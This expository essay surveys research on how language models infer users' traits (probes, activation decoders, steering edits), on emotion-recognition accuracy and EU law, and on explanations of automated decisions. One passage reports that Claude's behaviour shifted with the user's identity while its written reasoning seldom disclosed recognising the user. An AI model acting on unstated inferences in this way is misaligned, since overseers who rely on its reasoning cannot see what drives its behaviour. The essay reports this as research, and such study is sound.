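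Revealed belief is hard to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so the request was affecting the result. They eventually found two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for an obituary, but only for gender and only in the smaller of the two models they studied. Anyone who uses this method should first try the requests without a preceding conversation, to see what the model assumes by default.

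### Decoders that answer in words

Where a probe reads one preset attribute, an *activation decoder* is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues trained theirs in four steps:

1. They generated background instructions that reveal something about a user, for example that the user exercises a few times a month. They paired each with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day. The set covered 80 attributes.
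2. They ran each pair through Llama-3.1 and kept it only if the answer assumed the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the instruction. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, about one pair in five survived, which left 78,964.
3. They saved the activations from the user's question but not from the instruction.
4. They fed these activations to a copy of Llama in place of ordinary words, along with a question about the user, and trained the copy to give the right answer.

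The third step addresses much of the problem Garg found in TalkTuner's data. A question about calories does not reveal how often someone exercises, so counting the question's words would not help a decoder infer it. The decoder has to rely on what the model carried over from the instruction.

The researchers tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder identified the participant's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the participants' actual genders did. This suggests that the decoder picks up what the model assumes, even when the assumption is wrong. But the 73% covers only one attribute in one small model, and only conversations in which the infobox and the obituary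 implied the same gender.

The decoder identified gender 47% of the time with the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. Asking that model directly worked only 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, so asking may become less reliable as models improve. The decoder's 47% is still weak, since always guessing the same gender would score about as well in a balanced sample. For less sensitive attributes, asking the smaller model directly often worked well, and it takes far fewer resources than training a decoder.

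In control tests, Choi and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to report a new value, and then checked the model's behaviour. The behaviour mostly followed when the decoder was connected to every layer. With a decoder that read a single middle layer, the reading changed but the behaviour changed much less, even though the two decoders had been about equally good at reading. A display with a correction button, if built on the single-layer decoder, could therefore show that a user's correction had been made while the chatbot behaved much as before.

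As a further check, the researchers found small groups of neurons, the model's basic computing units, that push it towards a particular country. They amplified the 14 neurons for France while the model processed descriptions of users from elsewhere, such as one who starts every day with a bowl of kimchi stew. Both the model's behaviour and the decoder's reading moved towards France. The decoder had never trained on edits of this kind, so it is less likely that it had only learned quirks of its training data.

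A decoder's answer can be fluent but wrong. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Transluce design that compresses the activations into a short list of concepts and gives the decoder only those. A person can then inspect the concepts behind an answer.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a method that needs no questions or labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two models together. One describes an activation h in words, and the other tries to rebuild h from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, where ĥ is the rebuilt version, so the description has to carry as much of the information in h as possible. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the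 activations, and their descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The investigation led them to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

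The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. An engineer investigating a fault can use the descriptions as hints and confirm them by other means. They are less suitable as a list of facts to show a user, who can't tell which details the describing model made up.

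### Measuring and removing the effect of a cue

Probes and decoders start from an attribute and look for it in the activations, whereas Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, start from a change in the answer and look for what accompanies it. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations on the same topic. One conversation in each pair contained cues associated with a group, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or of playground games, and the other had neutral filler in the same places. Neither named the group, and both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

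The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups through five open models. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users changed them in none. Cues for most of the other groups had an effect in only some models.

For each pair, the researchers took the activations A at the end of the film request and measured how far apart the two versions were:

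s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The vertical bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. Dividing by the activations for the bare request makes layers of different scale comparable. The researchers averaged s over the layers through which the cue affected the output, and compared this average with how different the recommended films were, judged by their plot summaries.

The highest of several dozen correlations was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. For the Black and child cues, the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.82 depending on the model, and where cues did not change the recommendations, the correlations were mostly weak. So s is a fair gauge of how strongly a cue will affect the answer, at least when the effect is large.

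Measuring s does not show that the model inferred anyone's race or age. After a conversation about playground games, the model may bring up children's films because of the topic, without concluding anything about who is typing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. To measure s for their own chat, a user would also have to write a neutral version of the chat first.

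The researchers then tried to remove the effect. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral activations to get a direction v of length one, and applied this operation while the model generated its answer:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

The term v · h measures how much of the activation h lies along v. Setting α = 1 removes that part exactly. Larger values reverse its direction, and α = 5 also makes it four times its original size.

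In one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, the edit at α = 5 cut the share of films associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points, while a random direction made almost no difference. On the same model, the edit moved recommendations up to 9.2 times as far from the cued ones as an instruction to ignore demographics did. The ratio is so large partly because the instruction barely worked in that case, producing a shift of 0.006 compared with 0.055 for the edit. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Users therefore can't assume that a chatbot will ignore their gender when they ask it to.

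The comparison slightly favors the edit over the instruction, because α = 5 reverses the signal rather than just deleting it. The distance score also improves with any drift away from the cued answer, even drift unrelated to the attribute. But the edit did little damage elsewhere. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

Removing one attribute without disturbing another proved harder. Yan and colleagues tested this with conversations that carried two kinds of cue, such as race and gender. The share of films associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only 3 of those. The cleanest result was in Mistral-7B, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by about 17 points and barely changed race-associated ones. In Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove race cut race-associated films by 13 points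 but also cut age-associated ones by 10.

Some of this interference occurs because the directions for different attributes partly overlap. If the directions for gender and age have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations 8 units along the gender direction also moves them 2.4 units along the age direction. Yan and colleagues subtracted this overlap before making their edits, but the side effects still appeared in Qwen3-8B, so later layers must also mix the attributes.

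Holmov and colleagues had the same difficulty with another method. They compressed a model's picture of its user into 128 numbers, altered those numbers, and wrote the result back into the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answer about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% when they steered the ordinary activations. Their method also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. TalkTuner's steering assumes that its four attributes are independent, so a user who corrects their gender there may also change their apparent income. A correction tool should report any changes to attributes the user did not edit.

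This kind of edit should also not be called deletion, because Yan and colleagues measured only the recommendations and did not check whether a probe could still find the attribute in the activations afterwards. Removal is also not always desirable, since removing the signal for a child's age takes away age-appropriate suggestions along with the stereotyped ones.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

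Every method so far needs the model's activations. Researchers can get these from Llama, Mistral or Qwen, which anyone can download and run. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not give users the activations, so Anthropic can read Claude's picture of a user but the user can't. Anthropic has released trained versions of its description tool for some open models, but each version works only on the model it was trained for. Holmov and colleagues found that three open models represent users in similar ways. When they translated one model's user vector for a second model and inserted it, the second model's inference about the user changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, against 30% for a random translation. Inserting the vector still required access to the second model's activations.

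People without access to a model's activations can only study its behaviour. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts and gave them opinions on abortion, gun rights, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a political party. They asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh chats. The account with typically Republican views got answers that mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the one with typically Democratic views got more mentions of "democracy" and "global". This was true whether the opinions were in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions. The study is small, and it can't show whether ChatGPT inferred a party or just responded to the four stored opinions, a difference that someone with access to the activations could at least look for.

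Larger behavioural tests can detect much subtler effects. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 different user identities through its coding tool and compared its behaviour on tasks where the user's identity should not matter. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points for well-known people in AI, and by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Yet Claude's written reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for reading its activations, at least for this kind of inference.

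These tests took thousands of runs, which an ordinary user can't match with one account and one identity. A company could give users much of the missing information without releasing its model, by running the probe or decoder on its own servers and showing each user the result. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* presents TalkTuner as a reason to discuss whether AI developers should have to be more transparent. A rule that only required a display would let the company choose the attributes, the training conversations and the tests. To judge such a display, an inspector would need to know how the probe compares with word counts, whether it matches the model's revealed beliefs on real conversations, and whether changing a label changes the answers.

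## Judging whether an inference is right: the case of emotion recognition

Suppose a call-centre worker sees that her employer's monitoring software labelled her "distressed" that afternoon, but she says she was fine. A probe or a settings page can establish that a system holds an inference, but someone still has to decide whether it is true. Documents could settle a dispute about her age or income, but not one about how she felt. Whether she was "distressed" also depends on what the software's makers meant by the word when they trained it.

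### What the software learns to predict

Emotion-recognition software infers emotion from a person's face, voice, words, or body signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. Its builders collect recordings, label each one, and train a neural network to predict the label from the recording. Some systems choose among categories such as anger or relief. Others place the person on two scales: *valence*, which runs from negative to positive, and *activation* (or arousal), which runs from calm to excited.

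The type of recording limits what a system can detect. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) found in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that models working from the sound of a voice were best at inferring activation, while models that read a transcript were sometimes better at inferring valence. Heart rate and sweat mostly reflect activation, so they can't easily distinguish fear from delight, or either emotion from physical exertion.

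The label matters even more, because it defines what the output means. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used a network that processes video of a face at six frames per second. They trained it on 342,546 ratings of 247,292 YouTube clips by English speakers in India, who ticked every expression they saw. The network predicts the share of raters who would tick each label. A score of 0.7 for anger means that seven in ten raters would be expected to call the face angry, whether or not the person is angry.

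In some datasets, the label is the emotion that researchers asked an actor to perform. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, an analysis of actors' poses found that actors used a variety of facial movements to portray the same emotion, and that similar poses did not reliably express the same emotion.

For most large datasets, onlookers watch a recording and say what they think the person feels. They often disagree about which emotion it is, but they agree more about valence, which is whether the person seems to feel good or bad. For IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, *Beyond Text* (2026) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.279 for emotion categories and 0.680 for valence.

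Labels from the person concerned are rare. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and activation. One-word self-reports are also cruder than they look. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), participants often chose one label, such as "Tired" or "Depressed", and then wrote an account that complicated or even redefined it. The worker who rejects the label "distressed" might accept "fed up with the new rota".

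### The dispute over faces

Much emotion recognition software relies on the view that people scowl when angry and smile when happy dependably enough for others to read the feeling from the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this the common view and tests it in two parts. *Reliability* is how often angry people scowl, Pr(scowl | anger). *Specificity* is how rarely people scowl when they are not angry. Someone who sees a scowl wants to know how likely it is that the person is angry, Pr(anger | scowl), which by Bayes' rule depends on both reliability and specificity, and on how common anger is.

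Barrett and colleagues rated reliability as weak for spontaneous expressions among adults in urban societies, which on the scale they used means that the expected expression appears in about 20% to 40% of cases. They rated specificity as unknown because many studies had not reported it, so one of the numbers needed to calculate Pr(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry, was missing.

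In two field studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, the kind that also raises the cheeks and that many people take as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

The review also explains why earlier studies had found stronger links. Researchers often asked participants to match a face to one of about six emotion words. Given other options, people label a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear as a threat. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a face varies with context far more than people commonly assume, not that faces are meaningless.

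Researchers continued to argue about how strongly emotions are linked to facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

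A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that this association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that the association would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different moments.

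A correlation of 0.30 can support both conclusions. It is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, which is what the theorists are arguing about, but it is of little help in judging one person. If both intensities follow a normal distribution with correlation r, someone whose expression is stronger than the median also has a stronger feeling than the median with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

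which for r = 0.30 is about 0.60. A coin would be right half the time.

Cowen and colleagues provide the best evidence that faces are informative, and their data show the same gap between groups and individuals. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what the viewers felt. Facial reactions averaged over many viewers predicted the average reported experience of a video with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Even then, the recording was used to predict what the average viewer felt, which is easier to test than what the person in the recording felt.

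Their explanation is that individuals vary enormously. One American viewer's face captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. If a is that share, their formula implies that N viewers capture Na / (1 + (N − 1)a), so ten would capture about 63%. A film studio could learn a lot from filming fifty people as they watch a trailer, but an employer who points a camera at one worker learns much less about that worker.

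Conditions in the study were also favourable. The researchers told participants to "Use your face expressively", which few people do while working at a desk. Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-recognition software. A model trained on American faces had a correlation of 0.01 on Japanese ones. The correlation rose to 0.67 after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to show their feelings, though only 61 people took the Japanese survey. A product without this adjustment could classify reserved people as feeling nothing.

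### Scores against onlookers and scores against the person

General-purpose AI models now do well at judging how a face looks to others. The benchmark EmoNet-Face-HQ contains 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. An image generator made the portraits, so there are no real feelings to check the ratings against, and the experts' opinions are the only possible standard. The experts often disagree. For one portrait, one expert gave relief the maximum score of 7 and two marked it as absent.

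The benchmark's creators had concluded that models that take both images and text did no better than guessing on average. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) found that the test largely caused this result. One of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to make up the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with an expert.

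Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability each model gave to "yes". On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, the models' average score rose from 0.425 to 0.553, while agreement between two experts scored 0.468. All eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, but only one beat the combined judgement of three experts. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore means little unless the testers report how they asked the question and read the answer.

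Results on video and conversation are less impressive. In a pilot test for *EmoS* (2026), Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash each got less than 70% right when choosing among six basic emotions and neutral. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) counted a prediction as correct if even one human annotator had chosen that emotion, but models still regularly missed fear and disgust, mostly by choosing a more common emotion. This pattern is a problem for software meant to find the few people in distress.

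All of those scores are based on onlookers' labels. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues had 123 American social media users label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The models averaged 0.40 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a labeller misses emotions the post's author chose or adds others. People who shared the author's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and other people averaged 0.28. Averaged across emotions, only 38% of the models' labels matched one the author had chosen.

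The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The people who wrote the posts labelled the emotions they believed a post expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt. Still, the models came closer to those labels than human readers did, which matters for the argument about banning such models.

El-Tawil and colleagues compared models, onlookers and speakers directly. They used MuSE, a set of unscripted monologues, and the acted conversations of IEMOCAP. Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient:

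CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The result is 1 only if the ratings are identical, and it drops if one set is consistently higher than the other.

| Comparison | MuSE, activation | MuSE, valence | IEMOCAP, activation | IEMOCAP, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
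| Onlookers and speaker | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Best model and onlookers | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Best model and speaker | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the MuSE dataset, the best models agreed fairly well with onlookers about how excited a speaker was, but hardly at all with the speaker. For valence, meaning how positive or negative the emotion was, they scored 0.34 against the speakers' own ratings. A model that copied the onlookers perfectly would have scored 0.35, so imitating onlookers more closely would barely improve that score.

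IEMOCAP looks better partly because its scenes are acted, and perhaps also because its speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, whereas MuSE's speakers did so straight after talking. Someone who watches a recording of herself sees what an onlooker sees, so her rating may partly describe how she came across.

The study also found that models did well when the content mattered a lot to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate this importance from 1 to 5. At level 5, the same model's valence predictions reached 0.8 against the speaker's own rating on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, scores on MuSE were close to zero. The researchers manually reviewed only a tenth of the importance ratings, so the exact figures could change. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that models may do poorly in call centres, where workers spend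 much of the day discussing customers' problems that matter little to them personally.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, of whom 50 are distressed. Its software correctly flags 40 of the distressed workers (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). Only 40 of the 135 flagged workers (30%) are distressed, although the software is right about most workers.

A manager then asks everyone the software flagged whether they are distressed. All 95 of the wrongly flagged workers say no, and so do 20 of the 40 who are distressed, perhaps because they don't want their manager to know. Of the 115 denials, 20 (17%) are mistaken or untrue. A denial should therefore lower the manager's estimate that a flagged worker is distressed from 30% to 17%. A worker who denies it is probably fine, but she is still more than three times as likely to be distressed as a worker picked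 at random.

How much a denial should count depends on what it costs to admit the truth, and on how common distress is to begin with. The table keeps the same software and still assumes that everyone it wrongly flags denies the label:

| Setting | Distressed among those flagged | Distressed people who deny it | Distressed among those who deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, as above | 40 of 135 (30%) | 50% | 20 of 115 (17%) |
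| Firm where admitting distress may cost the job | 40 of 135 (30%) | 95% | 38 of 133 (29%) |
| Firm with a confidential counsellor | 40 of 135 (30%) | 10% | 4 of 99 (4%) |
| Crisis line, half of 1,000 callers distressed | 400 of 450 (89%) | 50% | 200 of 250 (80%) |

Where workers fear for their jobs, a denial is almost no evidence, because nearly everyone will deny the flag whether or not it is right. The flag is no stronger as a result, so the manager's estimate stays at the original 30%. An employer who wants honest corrections has to make it safe for workers to give them, which probably means having someone other than the manager ask. On the crisis line, a volunteer would be right to stay with a caller who denies being distressed.

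Continuous monitoring adds false alarms. If the software checked everyone once a day for 20 working days and its errors were independent, 88% of the workers who were never distressed would be flagged at least once. Real errors are probably not independent. A man whose face at rest resembles a scowl might be flagged nearly every day while his colleagues never are, and his repeated denials could start to look suspicious.

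The calculation also depends on how the vendor measured the 80%. If the vendor used onlookers' labels, the software catches 80% of the people who look distressed to others, but the share it catches of people who feel distressed is unknown. A buyer should ask whose judgement the figure is based on before using it in a calculation like this.

### When the person may not know

A person can also sincerely deny an inference that is correct. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) uses the Johari Window, a model from 1950s psychology that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. The person and others both know the Open Self, only the person knows the Hidden Self, and nobody yet knows the Unknown Self. The Blind Self consists of attributes that algorithms have discovered but the person has not, such as a risk of addiction or bankruptcy.

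They argue that consent rules protect the Open and Hidden Self but largely miss the Blind Self, because people can't object to inferences they don't know exist. They also describe an "accuracy trap", in which people have a right to correct facts but not to challenge what others conclude from them. If a shop correctly records that someone bought cheap alcohol and a lender concludes that he is a financial risk, he has no false record to correct. They propose a software agent on the user's side that would simulate what companies could infer from the user's data before the user shares it, but they have not built or tested one.

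The idea of the Blind Self assumes that the algorithm is right. If software labels a worker "distressed" and she sincerely disagrees, she may lack insight or the software may be wrong. Telling which requires evidence other than her own report and the software's output. The proposed agent would not help here, because it predicts what a company could infer without checking whether the inference is true.

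Medicine sometimes has such evidence. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and many people who have it feel nothing. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of an Apple Watch feature designed to detect it. Of 419,297 participants, 2,161 received a notification of an irregular pulse. The researchers sent a patch that records an electrocardiogram to those who followed up, and 450 people returned one with usable data. The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of them.

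The other 66% of notifications were not necessarily false, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and participants put the patch on about two weeks after the notification, on average. When the watch sent another notification during the patch recording, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. So a person who feels fine should neither dismiss a notification nor assume it is correct. An ECG settles the question without relying on the watch's inference or the person's feelings.

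No test measures distress independently of self-reports, the way an ECG measures the heart's activity. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that a multimodal AI model captured the way the brain organises emotions more accurately than people's self-reports did, which is a reason not to treat self-reports as infallible. But researchers can attach a word like "distress" to a pattern of brain activity only by asking people what they feel, and the same applies to mood signals from a brain implant. Because these measures depend on self-reports for their meaning, they can show that a report is inconsistent with a person's other reports, but they can hardly show that people in general are wrong about what they feel.

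Whose word should win therefore depends on what exactly the system claims:

- If it claims that someone *feels* distressed, the person's own account should normally win, especially when she loses nothing by admitting it.
- If it claims that she *sounded* distressed, onlookers are better judges. She may have been calm and still have worried a customer.
- If it claims that she has a medical condition or is too tired to drive, an independent test should win over both her and the software.
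- If she has a strong reason to hide the truth and no independent test exists, the question stays open, and the employer should do only what would be acceptable if the inference were false. Offering her a break meets that standard, and a note in her personnel file does not.

### Emotion recognition at work

Workers tend to see emotion recognition software as a threat. The 15 American workers interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) regarded it as a deep violation of their privacy. Some expected to manage their expressions to hide their real feelings from it. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written survey answers from 395 American adults. Respondents saw possible benefits, such as support for their wellbeing or less biased managers, but the risks outweighed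 them. They feared for their jobs and expected the software to worsen stigma, including around race, disability and mental health. Some expected to comply by performing the right emotions, while others expected to refuse, for instance by quitting.

The survey measured people's expectations, and their behavior under real monitoring could differ. But if workers put on a cheerful face for the camera, the software will miss more of those who are distressed, and its accuracy in a laboratory test will be a poor guide to its accuracy in the office. Pretending to be cheerful is also extra work, especially for the workers who feel worst.

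Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left the existing prohibitions unchanged, according to *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, published by the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

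In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Neither general stress monitoring nor software for detecting burnout or depression at work counts as a safety measure, so the firm with 1,000 workers could not lawfully use its system on faces or voices in the EU. Detecting tiredness in a pilot or driver is allowed because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing patterns. The ban therefore does not cover software that judges a worker's mood only from the wording of her emails, although Li and colleagues' results give no reason to think text is a safer basis.

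Outside work and education, emotion recognition is mostly legal. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says that organisations using it must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, unless the system is used to detect, prevent or investigate crime. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as testing and human oversight, will apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027.

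The duty to inform does little to help someone check an inference. An insurer may tell a customer who phones that software is analysing her voice, but this rule does not require it to tell her that the software labelled her angry. She would need to make an access request to find that out, and then she would need some way to appeal.

### Should the law ban inferences that people cannot check?

The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues list: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which explains why consent would not be enough. A worker who can refuse monitoring only by leaving her job has not really agreed to it. She also can't disprove an inference about her feelings, so any procedure for correcting errors would leave her employer to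 decide between her account and the software's output.

Better accuracy would not remove every reason for a ban. If software could correctly identify distressed workers, they could no longer choose to keep their distress from their manager.

Banning all inferences that their subjects cannot check would go much too far, however. Nobody can check by introspection whether their heart is fibrillating, which is why a watch that detects fibrillation is useful. People may also want software to infer their emotions, as when a patient tracks her moods between appointments. The software acts on her behalf, she can switch it off, and a wrong reading does her little harm.

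Defenders of the software can also point out that if the law bans it, managers will still judge workers' faces. In Li and colleagues' study, human readers were worse than the models at naming what an author meant to express. A manager's hunch is even harder to contest because it has no record or error rate. This is a fair objection to the claim that a ban protects workers from bad inferences. But a manager can't watch 1,000 people all day, and a worker may find it easier to tell a manager that he misread her than to dispute a score that looks like a measurement.

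A better test for a ban is whether anyone can check the inference against independent evidence, and who is harmed if it is wrong. Heart monitoring passes because an ECG can check the inference and the patient gets the result. Monitoring workers for distress fails both parts of the test. The EU rightly allows the first and bans the second, but its rule depends on the place and the type of data, so it also allows an insurer to score the emotion in a caller's voice and an employer to do the same with a worker's emails. Those inferences are no easier to verify than the ones the law forbids.

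## Asking for an explanation and testing it

A caller who learns that her insurer's software scored her as angry still doesn't know what led to the score or whether it affected her claim. To check the system, she needs an explanation that gives the evidence it used, the conclusion it drew, and the effect of that conclusion on the outcome. If an assistant suggests a flight to Lisbon, for example, a complete explanation might read: "You mentioned a seminar, so I assumed you were a student and put the cheapest flight first. Otherwise I would have suggested the 10 a.m. departure." The traveller can dispute any part of this, perhaps by replying that she mentioned the seminar because she teaches it.

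Most explanations give only one of these parts. Suppose a video site restricts the accounts of users it takes for minors. It measures a, the share of a user's viewing time that goes to gaming videos, and b, the share that falls on weekday afternoons. If 2a + b is at least 1, it treats the user as a minor. A nurse who works nights has a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so her score is 1.2 and the site restricts her account. When she asks why, she could get any of these answers:

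| Kind of explanation | What the nurse might read | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| General description | "We use your activity to estimate your age." | The site estimates ages, but she can't tell what it concluded about her |
| "Why am I seeing this?" notice | "You watch gaming videos." | One piece of the evidence |
| Feature attribution | "Gaming added 0.8 to your score and afternoon viewing added 0.4." | The evidence and its weight, but not what the score means |
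| Counterfactual | "If gaming had been 25% of your viewing, we would not have restricted your account." | One change that would have altered the outcome, but not the conclusion about her age |
| The model's own account | "I assumed you were a teenager because you watch so much gaming." | Possibly everything she needs, if it is true |

A *feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs. That is easy here because the site adds two terms, but for a neural network the shares depend on the method used to calculate them. Even exact shares can mislead. Without her afternoon viewing, the nurse's score would be 0.8 and the site would not have restricted her account, but she might assume that the viewing hardly mattered because gaming accounts for two thirds of her score.

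### What Facebook's ad notices left out

Facebook was the first social media platform to put a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to its ads. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested the notices that the button shows. They collected ads and notices from 35 volunteers through a browser extension, then bought ads and aimed them at the same volunteers. They could then compare the notices for those ads with the targeting they had chosen.

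In 79 of these experiments, the ads targeted people by two or three attributes at once, but every notice that came back showed only one. When the attributes were of the same type, the notice always showed the most common one, such as an interest in video games (915 million users) rather than photography (659 million). An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

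The notices also mentioned criteria that nobody had chosen. In 65 experiments, the researchers specified no location, but the notices still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived where the volunteer was. Because the notices presented this only as a possible reason, Andreou and colleagues call them misleading rather than incorrect.

A separate page listed the interests Facebook had inferred about each user, with a reason for each. About 97% of the 9,929 reasons were too vague to act on. For example, Facebook would say that the user had liked a page related to an interest, but not name the page. The reasons may well have been true. When the researchers set up a new account and liked 22 pages, Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to liked pages. But a user who wanted to remove one of those interests would not have known which page to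 unlike.

According to Quartz, Facebook replied that its review process aims to catch advertisers' disguised targeting before the ads appear. Quartz also reports that people wanted the notices to be specific but found very exact ones creepy, and would rather read that they were loyal to a brand than see their purchases listed.

These results describe Facebook in 2018. Even a perfect notice of this kind would have explained only what the advertiser asked for, not how Facebook chose that ad over competing ads. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since moved much of its ad targeting to AI models, so the advertiser's choices now explain less of why a particular person sees an ad.

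### The smallest change that flips the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies explain each automated decision with a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. The bank does not have to describe how its model works, and the applicant learns something they can check or act on.

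To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to the person's data that produces a different result. If x is the person's data, f(x) is the model's score and y′ is the score that would change the decision, the program looks for altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the altered data's score is far from the target, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice, the program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. This is much like training a model, except that the program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data.

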